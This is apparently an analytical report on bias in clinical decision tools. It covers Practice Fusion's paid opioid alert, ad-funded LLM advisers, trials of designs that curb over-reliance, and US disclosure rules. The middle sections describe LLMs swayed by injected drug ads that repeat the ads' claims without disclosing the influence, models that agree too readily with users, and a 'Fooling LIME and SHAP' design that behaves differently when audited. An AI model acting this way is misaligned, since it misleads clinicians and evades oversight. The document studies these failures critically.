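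The finished alert encouraged doctors to assess a patient's pain. Crowell & Moring's *Practice Fusion Settlement Highlights Government's Increasing Focus on Health Information Technology Certification* quotes one condition for the next step: the patient had reported pain of four or higher on the pain scale twice within four months. The doctor then saw a menu of treatments, including physical therapy, education, non-opioid painkillers, and both short-acting and extended-release opioids.

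The menu listed only real pain treatments, but the alert did not discuss which ones suited the patient. The approved labelling for Purdue's leading product reserved it for pain severe enough to need round-the-clock, long-term opioid treatment, and only when other treatments would not work. Two scores of four out of ten fall far short of that. In the year the alert appeared, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued new guidelines advising doctors who were starting a patient on opioids for chronic pain to use immediate-release ones. Prosecutors said the alert was inconsistent with those guidelines. According to the law firm Covington, they also said it failed the government's quality measures.

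The alert ran from July 2016 until spring 2019 and went off about 230 million times, according to the Los Angeles Times. STAT (2020) reports that doctors started more than 700,000 pain care plans because of it in 2016 and 2017, and that 20% to 33% of the plans involved opioids. More than 140,000 patients received an opioid prescription after an alert. The figures cover different periods, but they suggest that the alert affected many patients even though fewer than one in a hundred alerts led to a care plan.

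Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million in January 2020, including a criminal fine of about $25.4 million and forfeiture of the nearly $1 million it had received. The other $118.6 million settled civil claims, some unrelated to opioids. The government alleged that the company had made similar deals over thirteen other alerts, and that it had obtained federal certification for its software by misrepresenting what the software could do. Practice Fusion admitted the opioid scheme, but the other claims remain allegations. Under the agreement, prosecutors deferred the criminal charges, and an independent body must approve any sponsored alert before the company can use it.

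### Why did doctors not suspect it?

Unlike a typical drug advertisement, this alert did not promote a specific brand, so Purdue split the cost equally among its three extended-release products. Doctors saw what looked like a routine reminder to assess pain, followed by a menu with several harmless options. The alert appeared in the same software that showed warnings about allergies and drug interactions, which doctors had good reason to heed.

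In April 2014 a Practice Fusion employee warned a colleague by email that letting a sponsor influence clinical decisions had legal implications that a marketing banner did not. Doctors who see a banner at least know that someone is trying to sell them something, but they may then assume that the rest of the screen is free of advertising.

Three officials from the federal health department's inspector general's office asked how a doctor treating a patient could tell a biased alert from an objective one. As Managed Healthcare Executive's *Intentional Bias EHR Clinical Decision Support Tools May Be Criminal* reports, they compared a biased alert to a trusted colleague who is secretly a sales representative. They added that no authority had to approve such tools before vendors installed them. They suggested that buyers, who usually can't inspect the code, should make vendors declare that commercial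 interests have not influenced it. Practice Fusion might well have signed such a declaration, since its agreement with the Department of Justice says it did not disclose the scheme even after prosecutors had formally demanded documents about the drug maker.

The deception in the alert did not depend on machine learning. The alert's rules were simple enough to write on a card, but a doctor who had read them would still not have known who had paid for them or why. This opacity came from deliberate concealment, and an interpretable model offers no protection against that.

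### What the alert did to prescribing

Some of the 140,000 patients who received opioids after an alert would have received them anyway, so that figure doesn't measure the alert's effect. *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision* (Li and Zhou, 2025) estimates the effect by comparing doctors who had adopted Practice Fusion's software in 2011 with others in the same federal incentive programme for electronic records. The two groups' prescribing did not differ significantly before 2015. From 2016 to 2018, the Practice Fusion doctors made 5.9% more Medicare claims a year than the other group for long-acting opioids, which include extended-release drugs.

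By another of Li and Zhou's measures, the alert added about 2.3 long-acting opioid claims per 10,000 claims for all drugs, where the average was about 24. No individual doctor would have noticed this change. It shows up only when researchers combine many doctors' records and compare them with those of a group without the alert.

The difference persisted after Practice Fusion removed the alert. From 2019 to 2021, its doctors made 11.6% more long-acting opioid claims than the others. This average is higher than the earlier one because the gap widened gradually while the alert was running and then levelled off.

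The evidence points to a change in doctors' habits rather than continued requests from patients who had become addicted. More patients received these drugs, but the amount per patient did not rise. The effect was also about as large among doctors who had new patients because they had moved or changed employer. Li and Zhou estimate that changed habits accounted for about 54% of the effect even while the alert was active.

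State limits on opioid prescribing did not noticeably reduce the effect. The effect was smaller among doctors with more experience prescribing long-acting opioids, and the lasting effect was smaller in states where the 2020 settlement attracted more public attention. Doctors were not randomly assigned to the software, so those who chose a free product may have differed from the others in ways that affected their later prescribing. But to explain these results, such a difference would have to appear at the same time as the alert and persist after doctors moved.

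### Advisers paid for by advertising

OpenEvidence, a Miami company, offers an LLM-based tool that answers clinical questions in prose and cites medical literature. Clinicians at the University of Texas Medical Branch have been able to use it within patients' electronic records since March 2026 (UTMB, 2026). *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the company offered to connect the tool to the records system of any American hospital or practice. By then it had partnerships with more than 500 health systems and provider groups, according to *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (Pennic, 2026). The offer covers any certified records system and carries no licence or integration fees.

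Advertising pays for the free access. EBSCO's *Are physicians easy prey?* objects that a drug advertisement can appear while a doctor waits for an answer. It notes that international recommendations for medical journals advise against selling advertisements to run beside articles about the same product. EBSCO sells a competing product, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the comparison with journals is fair.

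OpenEvidence has a conflict of interest because it earns money from drug advertising while advising doctors who choose between drugs. This is a reason for others to check its advice, whether or not the conflict has ever affected an answer. Like Practice Fusion, OpenEvidence gives doctors free software that drug companies help pay for. But Practice Fusion also sold influence over its clinical advice and hid the sale from doctors, and there is no evidence that OpenEvidence has done this.

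In a June 2026 article in JAMA, summarised in Populer's *AI Powered CDS in Medicine*, Nina Singh and Michelle Mello propose several safeguards for tools of this kind:

- Companies should clearly separate advertisements from clinical answers and label them.
- There should be strict limits on choosing advertisements according to what a doctor has just asked.
- Health systems and professional organisations should keep the tools under review.

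The limit on targeting would probably cost companies the most. An advertisement for a blood thinner is worth most to the drug's maker when it reaches a doctor who has just asked about blood clots, which is also when it is most likely to affect a patient's treatment. Labels don't remove this problem, because a doctor who recognizes an advertisement can still remember the drug's name a minute later.

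Ad targeting becomes a more serious concern when a tool has access to patients' records. Pennic reports that six months after Cedars-Sinai, a hospital system in Los Angeles, introduced OpenEvidence, more than 60% of queries there drew on the patient's record. This should make the answers more useful. The free offer includes a business associate agreement, the contract that American privacy law requires when a company handles patient information for a hospital. Before accepting, a hospital should find out whether its staff will see advertisements and whether anything in a patient's record can influence which ones appear.

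Singh and Mello also recognise the case for advertising. Subscriptions would avoid some of the risks, but many clinicians don't work for an institution that subscribes. For a doctor in a small rural practice, the alternative to a free tool may be an old textbook or a general web search. If the tool helps that doctor choose the right kind of drug more often, patients could be better off even if advertising sometimes tilts the choice between two equally good brands. This argument is weaker for large hospitals, which can often afford a subscription. (A later section covers rules on naming a tool's funder and whether disclosing conflicts of interest helps.)

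### When the model reads the advertisement

An advertisement on the screen can influence the doctor. If it is part of the text that the model receives, it can also influence the model's answer. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested the effect on the answer in an experiment published in The Lancet Digital Health in November 2026. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes the experiment.

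One study gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by physicians. In the main experiment, the model had to choose one of four drugs for a patient. It received either the case alone or the case immediately preceded by a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. The advertisement described the product but didn't ask the model to recommend it. The patient's details and the four options stayed the same.

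Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% of the time with it. In four combinations of model and case, the share went from 0% to 100%. Two of these involved dapagliflozin, a drug for heart failure, according to Jeannot (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*. Jeannot also gives the differences between developers:

| Models | Increase in choice of the advertised drug |
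|---|---|
| All 12 models | 12.7 points |
| Google's three Gemini models | More than 20 points each |
| OpenAI's models | 3 to 18 points |
| Anthropic's three most advanced Claude models | No clear effect |

The tested models were the versions available in February 2026, and developers have since released newer ones. The tested models differed in how susceptible they were to advertising, which suggests that this susceptibility is avoidable in LLMs and that developers can reduce it.

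When models explained their choice in their own words, they mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9% of responses, with rates from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Yet responses that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% for other responses. The models' stated confidence did not change. A doctor would therefore often have read the manufacturer's arguments as if they were the model's own.

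The advertisements mostly shifted the choice between acceptable treatments. They did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. The likely harm to any one patient is therefore limited, but a shift towards expensive brands could still raise costs across a health system.

The experiment simulated conversations with one advertisement and one question each. Omar and colleagues did not measure effects on prescribing, costs or patients' health, and they tested general-purpose models, not specialist medical tools such as OpenEvidence. The effect found in the experiment would not arise if a company showed doctors an advertisement without passing its text to the model. The results show a vulnerability that any company combining advertisements with an LLM would need to guard against. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it planned to introduce advertising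 in ChatGPT.

### Why one answer reveals so little

Suppose a doctor receives an answer that recommends the advertised drug. With the advertisement present, this happens in 47.6 of every 100 responses. The model would have chosen the drug in 35 of every 100 without it, so if advertisements only ever push models towards a drug, the share of these answers that the advertisement changed is

$$\frac{47.6 - 35}{47.6} \approx 0.26$$

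About one in four recommendations would not have been made without the advertisement. The share would be higher if the advertisement sometimes stopped models from recommending the drug. All the recommendations may be medically sound, so checking them against a guideline won't reveal which ones were due to the advertisement.

A tester can detect the influence only by comparing many answers with and without the advertisement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 35% to 47.6% at the usual level of statistical significance, the tester would need about 240 independent answers of each kind. A hospital could do this if the company gave it a version of the tool without advertisements, but an individual doctor could not. Omar and colleagues recommend that developers and health systems run such comparisons, disclose when a model has received advertising, and keep promotional material away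 from clinical advice.

Jeannot, a physician, suggests that doctors ask the model what the alternatives are and why it recommends one over the others. Asking for alternatives seems more useful, because a list of other suitable drugs gives the doctor something to compare. The model's explanation may leave out what influenced its recommendation, as also happened in the experiments with misleading hints.

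Comparing answers with and without advertisements would still miss any marketing that a model absorbed during training. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in Nature Health in which five leading AI models strongly favoured familiar brands over alternatives with the same active ingredient. The models' choices often differed from what doctors prescribe, and substantially increased drug costs in a simulation. The preference was associated with how well known and visible online a product was. This doesn't prove that marketing caused the preference, but if it did, a company could influence the models without paying their developers. A doctor who consulted several models would often find that they recommended the same brand, and might mistake this for independent confirmation.

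### Explanations designed to mislead

A developer could also deliberately produce a false explanation to hide what a model relies on. In *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani built a model for deciding which defendants to release on bail that relied on race and gender, which most people would consider unacceptable. They then generated explanations that closely matched the model's decisions but mentioned only acceptable factors, such as a defendant's record. This is possible because some of those factors are correlated with race and gender, so a rule can reproduce most of the decisions without mentioning either.

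Participants with legal training saw different explanations of the same model, some of them misleading, and said whether they would trust the model. They were almost ten times as likely to trust it when given a misleading explanation as when given one that revealed its use of race and gender. The participants were not clinicians, but a doctor would have the same difficulty recognizing a misleading explanation.

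Dylan Slack, Lakkaraju and colleagues went on to deceive standard explanation methods in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). As described earlier, both methods work by feeding altered records to the model, and many of these don't look like real people. A record might combine a patient aged 20 with a diagnosis of advanced dementia, for example. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise such records and combined it with two models:

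$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{biased model}(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record} \\ \text{harmless model}(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks artificial} \end{cases}$$

A tool can use a biased model to make decisions about real people while the explanation method mostly examines a harmless one. In medicine, a sponsor's tool could recommend the sponsor's drug to nearly every real patient while SHAP attributed the recommendation to kidney function.

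Domen Vreš and Marko Robnik-Šikonja showed in 2021 that explanation methods are harder to fool if they use more realistic altered records. An auditor could also ignore the explanations and compare how often the tool recommends the sponsor's drug for real patients with how often independent specialists would prescribe it. Nobody is known to have used either deception in a medical product. But Practice Fusion's staff presented a sales campaign as a study, so a hospital should be cautious about relying on the seller's explanation alone.

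## Which designs help users reject wrong advice?

A hospital can reject a tool designed to sell drugs, but tools without that purpose also sometimes give wrong advice. Designers have tried to help users catch these errors by changing what appears on the screen and when. The main trials of these designs used written cases or members of the public, so they can't show how the designs would affect patients.

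A design can reduce over-reliance by making users better at telling right advice from wrong, or by making them more sceptical of all advice. In a hypothetical example, a tool gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them.

| Effect of a new design on users | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80 |
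| More sceptical | 64 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 76 |
| Better at telling right from wrong | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 84 |
| More trusting | 78 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 82 |

A trial that tested only wrong advice could not show whether users had become more sceptical of all advice or better at telling right advice from wrong, because they reject 12 of the 20 errors in both cases. Greater trust would look like an improvement in a trial that reported only overall accuracy, even though the more trusting users catch half as many errors as before.

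Most researchers report only overall accuracy. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) cites a review of 519 studies of LLMs in health care, more than 95% of which used accuracy as the main measure. The paper also describes an experiment in which 46 physicians received advice from an LLM that looked up and cited sources. Their accuracy rose by 11.8 percentage points, but they were less likely to resist a wrong recommendation when they thought its citations supported it.

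### Asking for the user's judgment first

Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes people think about a case before they can accept a tool's answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several such steps with people making choices about nutrition. One version showed the AI's explanation only if people asked for it. Together, the designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, according to *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026).

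Kokje and colleagues ran experiments in which members of the public judged whether two photographs showed the same man. Participants could also see the answer from a real AI model, which was correct for 92.5% of the pairs. In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer automatically for half the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the rest. They pressed the key only 27% of the time. Having to request the answer made them slightly less accurate when the AI was right and not clearly more accurate when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

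In another experiment, 86 people gave their own answer first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed. They handled these disagreements fairly well, switching to the AI's answer 59% of the time when it was right and only 16% of the time when it was wrong. But their final answers, calculated here from the published figures, show a weakness in the design.

| | AI's answer shown at once | Own answer first |
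|---|---|---|
| Errors when the AI was right | 6% | 4% |
| Errors when the AI was wrong | 28% | 38% |
| Correct answers overall | 92.3% | 93.2% |

The small overall difference could be due to chance. People made more errors on the pairs the AI got wrong because they made the same mistake themselves on 26% of those pairs. With no disagreement, nothing prompted them to look again. The design helped people use correct advice but did not protect them from the AI's mistakes.

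In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 American physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered before seeing it scored 82%. This difference could be due to chance, but the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points. Answering first also added about a minute and a half to a ten-minute case, after the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the instructions.

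The AI alone scored 87% and the physicians alone 75%, so being swayed by the AI would usually have helped. The order might matter more with a less accurate tool. The experiments with jurors suggested that a radiologist may also have a legal reason to read a scan unaided first.

### Warnings and confidence signals

A tool can also show how likely its advice is to be right. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. The trial was set up like the team's earlier one, except that it used ChatGPT-5.1 and gave both groups recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases.

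One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating was the average of the confidence scores that three LLMs from different developers gave the recommendation. In the plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered for the trial, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80%, scores of 65%, 75% and 85% would average 75% and produce a red light.

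Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. This is good evidence that the signals helped in the trial, but it doesn't establish that physicians became better at telling right advice from wrong. Half the recommendations contained errors, so the overall gain is the average of the change with right advice and the change with wrong advice. At least two different patterns would produce it:

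| | Change with right advice | Change with wrong advice | Average when half the advice is wrong | Average when a tenth is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better discrimination | 0 | +15.2 | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| More scepticism | −5 | +20.2 | +7.6 | −2.5 |

If the signals mainly made physicians more sceptical, adding them to a tool that is usually right could do harm. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare the two groups on cases where the advice was right and, separately, on cases where it was wrong.

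The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the three models to detect. The researchers created them by altering recommendations from GPT-5.1, which was one of the three models. A model is probably better at detecting an error someone else introduced than one it made itself. If all three models were wrong about a drug in the same way, the light could be green when it should be red.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when confidence signals are wrong. They gave 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI that was right about half of them. Participants answered each puzzle, saw the advice with a label of high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. For eight puzzles, the labels showed high confidence for right advice and low confidence for wrong advice, and for seven they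 were reversed.

Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with informative labels but by only 2 points on those with misleading ones. Misleading labels led people to accept more wrong advice, but they had a much larger effect on how people responded to right advice. Fregosi and colleagues found that participants whose first answer was wrong rejected right advice 0.54 times as often as they accepted it when the labels were informative, and 6.29 times as often when the labels were misleading.

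These participants followed the label rather than becoming generally more trusting or more sceptical, so they could tell right advice from wrong only as well as the label separated the two. A hospital should therefore check that a tool's confidence is calibrated on the hospital's own patients before showing that confidence to staff. The confidence LLMs state is particularly doubtful, since it did not change when drug advertisements influenced the models' recommendations.

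Signals of uncertainty may also fail to prevent over-reliance. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) describes an experiment on ways of presenting an AI's uncertainty in a skin cancer task. Participants' accuracy rose from 53% before they saw the AI's prediction to 67% afterwards. But accuracy rose only on cases the AI got right, and fell on every case the AI got wrong.

### Accuracy on similar cases

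A tool's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it is right about a particular patient, and a confidence score doesn't show why the tool might be wrong. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tried showing people how often an AI had been right about similar cases. The 272 participants, all members of the public, used details such as age, education and working hours to judge whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

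To find similar cases, the researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict when the AI would be wrong. The tree sorts people into groups through a series of questions about their details. For each new person, participants saw the AI's accuracy for that person's group, such as 82.5%.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI prediction | 79.0% |
| AI prediction and its overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
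| AI prediction and its confidence | 82.5% |
| AI prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Stating the AI's overall accuracy made people more willing to follow its advice, but by about the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong, so it didn't help them decide when to trust it. The increase for wrong advice could be due to chance.

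The other two signals did help people tell right advice from wrong when they were informative. The AI made eight errors in the 40 scored cases, and the researchers chose the cases so that four errors came with low figures and four with misleadingly high ones. The next table shows how each signal changed the odds that someone would follow the advice, compared with people who saw only the prediction. A value of 2 means the odds doubled.

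| Advice | With confidence | With accuracy on similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.06 | 2.23 |
| Wrong, with a low figure | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Wrong, with a high figure | 2.79 | 1.88 |

Neither signal clearly reduced how often people followed wrong advice overall, because the harm from high figures offset the benefit of low ones. Much of the improvement came from people following correct advice more often.

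In *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), several of the same researchers recommend this approach for clinical tools and describe accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original results don't support this. In those cases, people who saw the AI's accuracy on similar cases were more likely to follow the wrong advice than people who saw no signal. They may have been less misled than people who saw the AI's confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant.

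Telling people where a tool tends to fail can also lead them to rely on it more elsewhere. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), participants read descriptions of how an AI behaved on particular kinds of cases. In one task, their accuracy improved mainly because they relied on the AI more for the other cases. They may have assumed that advice without a warning was safe.

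An accuracy figure for similar patients could still be useful in care, because a nurse can compare it with what she knows about her patient. Hart's patient in Henderson, for example, was on dialysis, and a sepsis tool might be more or less accurate for people on dialysis than for others. But the figure is uncertain when the group is small. If a tool was right about 12 of 20 similar patients, its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%.

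### Tools that respond to the clinician's reasoning

Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* that most "decision support" gives doctors a ready-made conclusion that competes with their own. In their example, two patients have the same readings at one moment, but one is recovering and the other is getting worse. A model that uses only those readings makes the same prediction for both. They would prefer tools that help doctors follow how a patient is changing and reason under uncertainty.

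Everett and colleagues tested a tool that partly takes this approach. The physician and the AI each analysed the case. The AI then produced a table that listed the possible diagnoses, showed who had suggested each one, and summarised the evidence for and against it. The physician could question the AI before giving a final answer.

Physicians scored 75% with ordinary reference sources, well below both groups that used the tool. An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues used the same cases and found that access to ordinary GPT-4 hardly improved physicians' scores. Everett and colleagues attribute their better result to the tool's design, but neither group in their trial used an ordinary chatbot. Only 8% of their participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The instructions also told physicians to paste in the whole case, which may have helped as much as the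 table did.

Among the physicians who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after they saw the AI's analysis, and fell in 12. Some of the rises may have come from a second look at the case. The researchers did not plant any errors, so the trial can't show whether the table made physicians better at rejecting bad advice.

The physicians also influenced the AI. In a sample of cases, the AI listed all three of a physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not, even though its instructions were to ignore the physician's answer. The obvious remedy is to withhold that answer until the AI has finished its own analysis.

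One physician did catch an error by questioning the tool. The AI had described a patient as having a fever, and the physician pointed out that there was no fever in the case description. The AI agreed, citing a temperature of only 99.6°F. But a model that readily accepts correction may also do so when the doctor is wrong. Everett and colleagues note that LLMs tend to agree with their users, partly because developers train them on answers that people rate highly.

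### Changing who is responsible

Users might check advice more carefully if they felt responsible for the result. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) randomly assigned 96 physicians to four groups of 24. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, the physician could revise their own.

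The groups differed only in how the software described responsibility. One group received no statement about it. The second read that the physician was fully responsible, and the third read that physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. The fourth saw reminders about responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed.

| Responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 to 1) |
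|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Reminder at disagreement | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference, which suggests that liability alone may not make doctors check a tool's advice. Sharing responsibility equally made physicians much worse at judging how often they were right. It may also have made them less accurate, though that result could be due to chance.

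Some indirect evidence suggests that the reminders helped physicians tell right advice from wrong. Physicians who received reminders and those who shared responsibility started with similar accuracy and revised their diagnoses about equally often. But the reminder group ended up 22 percentage points more accurate, so they seem to have been better at choosing when to revise. Liu and Wu did not report separate results for right and wrong advice, which would have tested this directly.

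The gain is large for a short message, but each group had only 24 physicians, so the study needs repeating. Liu and Wu also warn that the reminders could lose their effect as physicians get used to them. A reminder triggered by disagreement also cannot help when the physician and the AI make the same mistake, a gap that also appeared in the face-matching experiment.

### Tools that decline to answer

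A tool can also spare users some wrong advice by abstaining when its prediction is uncertain. COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model, does this with real patients, but the before-and-after study there can't show how much the abstentions contributed.

Other tools could abstain whenever their confidence falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the remaining answers more accurate but reduces coverage, the share of cases that the tool answers. In an invented example, a tool assesses 100 patients:

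- In 40 cases its confidence is at least 90%, and it is right in 38 of them.
- In 35 cases its confidence is between 70% and 90%, and it is right in 28.
- In 25 cases its confidence is below 70%, and it is right in 14.

Suppose clinicians accept every answer the tool gives and get 60% of the other cases right by themselves.

| Lowest confidence at which the tool answers | Coverage | Accuracy of the tool's answers | Correct decisions per 100 patients |
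|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 100% | 80% | 80 |
| 70% | 75% | 88% | 81 |
| 90% | 40% | 95% | 74 |

The tool's answers are most accurate at the highest threshold, but patients do worst there because clinicians have to handle many cases the tool would have handled better. Ideally, the tool should abstain only when the clinician is more likely to be right, which requires information about the clinicians' errors as well as the tool's. Everett and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Bryan Wilder and others that used such information for breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The method trained a model to do best where pathologists were weakest and to recognize when to defer to them.

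Withholding advice when the tool's confidence is low doesn't make users any better at judging the advice they still receive, and they may check it less, as people tend to do with more accurate tools. It also doesn't remove errors that the tool makes with high confidence. In the income experiment, four of the AI's eight errors came with high confidence figures, so withholding advice when the figures were low would have removed only the other four.

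## What must be disclosed about a decision tool, and does disclosure protect anyone?

Developers or hospitals decide whether a tool abstains when its prediction is uncertain. Lawmakers have mostly left such design choices to them and have instead required companies to disclose facts about their tools. Which facts are useful depends on who receives them. A hospital choosing a sepsis model has weeks to find out which patients the developer tested it on. A nurse looking at an alert has a minute or two and needs to know whether that alert is right. A patient may only want to know that software played a part and whom to ask about it.

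### The American label

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for medical record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In 2021, 96% of hospitals had it.

ONC (2024) revised the certification criteria for decision support in a rule known as HTI-1. The rule defined a predictive tool as technology that derives relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). This definition covers both a sepsis score and a large language model. Companies did not have to include such tools in their software, but from the start of 2025,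 those that supplied one had to give users 31 facts about it. The rule called these facts source attributes, and many people called the list a model card or a nutrition label.

The attributes included the tool's developer and funder, its output, and its intended and unsuitable uses. They also covered the training data, tests for accuracy and fairness, and the schedule for updates. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. Developers could mark some entries, including those on outside testing, as unavailable. They also had to identify and reduce the risks of their tools, a duty known in the rule as intervention risk management.

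HTI-1 did not require a tool to be accurate, so the rule's value depended on what readers did with the disclosed facts. One line stating that the output was predicted cost would have given a buyer the most important fact about the care management algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs. A label for Epic's first sepsis model could have shown that the model's target came from billing codes, but not that the model would perform much worse in Michigan than in the company's own tests.

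Some harms come entirely from how an organisation uses a score. The California Department of Justice (2026) describes an algorithm at the University of California, San Francisco, that predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that clinics could double-book those slots. Clinics double-booked poorer and marginalised patients more often. An accurate label would not have prevented this unless someone had asked how double-booking would affect the patients who did turn up.

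Before HTI-1, federal certification rules from 2012 required software to let users see who had paid to develop alerts based on clinical evidence. Practice Fusion's opioid alert ran for almost three years while rules of this kind were in force. Disclosure rules depend on the company telling the truth or on somebody checking what it discloses.

### Why the government withdrew it

In December 2025 the office, then called ASTP/ONC (2025), proposed removing the source attributes and the risk management duty as part of a wider deregulatory rule, HTI-5. It gave several reasons:

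- President Trump had revoked the executive orders that HTI-1 cited, and a new order called for the removal of barriers to American AI.
- Software companies had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information.
- The expected benefits had not appeared. The office had forecast savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis models alone, and had found no research showing that the labels improved hospitals' choices.
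- The rule covered certified record software but not many other companies that sold similar tools.
- Developers had said that the requirements were costly and held back innovation.

The complaint about unequal treatment has some merit. A hospital could read a label for a model built into its record system and have no right to one for a competing product from an uncertified company. But this difference is as much a reason to extend the requirement as to abolish it, though the office acknowledged that it lacked the authority to extend it.

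ONC released the final rule on October 26, 2026. It removed 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, down from the 34 in the proposal, but the office went ahead with its plan for the labels. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule deletes the source attributes, the risk management duty and the duty to keep both up to date. The rule also deletes the older requirement to name an alert's funder, because it was in the same paragraphs. The changes take effect on December 28, 2026.

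The headline saving of $1.55 billion is for the whole rule, including many changes that have nothing to do with AI. It is the present value of saving about $108 million a year forever, discounted at 7% ($108.1 million ÷ 0.07 is about $1.54 billion).

According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a large majority of public comments opposed removing the label. The office acknowledged the value of transparency but replied that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and federal rules against discrimination.

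### Did anyone read the label?

The proposal stated that there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened a source attribute. This is much weaker than evidence that nobody had. The labels had existed for less than a year, and HTI-1 did not require anyone to publish how often users opened them, so there would probably be no public evidence even if hospitals were using them.

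The claim that clinicians lacked time came from a letter by the EHR Association, whose members sell record software and had to build the labels. The EHR Association (2026) later welcomed many of the changes in the final rule. It had an interest in the outcome but may well be right about clinicians. In the emergency department trial described earlier, doctors increasingly neglected a tool that they had to open themselves, and a page of facts about a tool is even easier to neglect.

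Critics reply that the label was not mainly for clinicians. In *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), company founder Michael Craige argues that it gave hospital buyers and quality committees a standard way to compare products and audit those they had bought. Without it, each hospital has to investigate each algorithm separately. The proposal had also dismissed this use, on the grounds that the office was wrong to assume the information would help organisations choose tools. But the support for this was again the lack of published evidence.

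California's attorney general had better evidence that hospitals needed the information. An inquiry that began in August 2022 found that many hospitals relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were fair. They generally knew little about the models because vendors treated the details as proprietary. Some hospitals had removed race from the data without checking whether this reduced bias. The inquiry began before HTI-1, so its findings show the problem the label was meant to solve but not whether the label solved it.

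Surveys consistently find demand for such information. The California Department of Justice cites one by the Coalition for Health AI, in which about 90% of about 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The Health IT End Users Alliance (2024) cites another, from 2023, in which nearly eight in ten physicians said a summary of a tool's purpose, abilities and limits would be most useful to them. But people often ask for information they never read, and the coalition surveyed its own members, who had joined because they cared about the subject.

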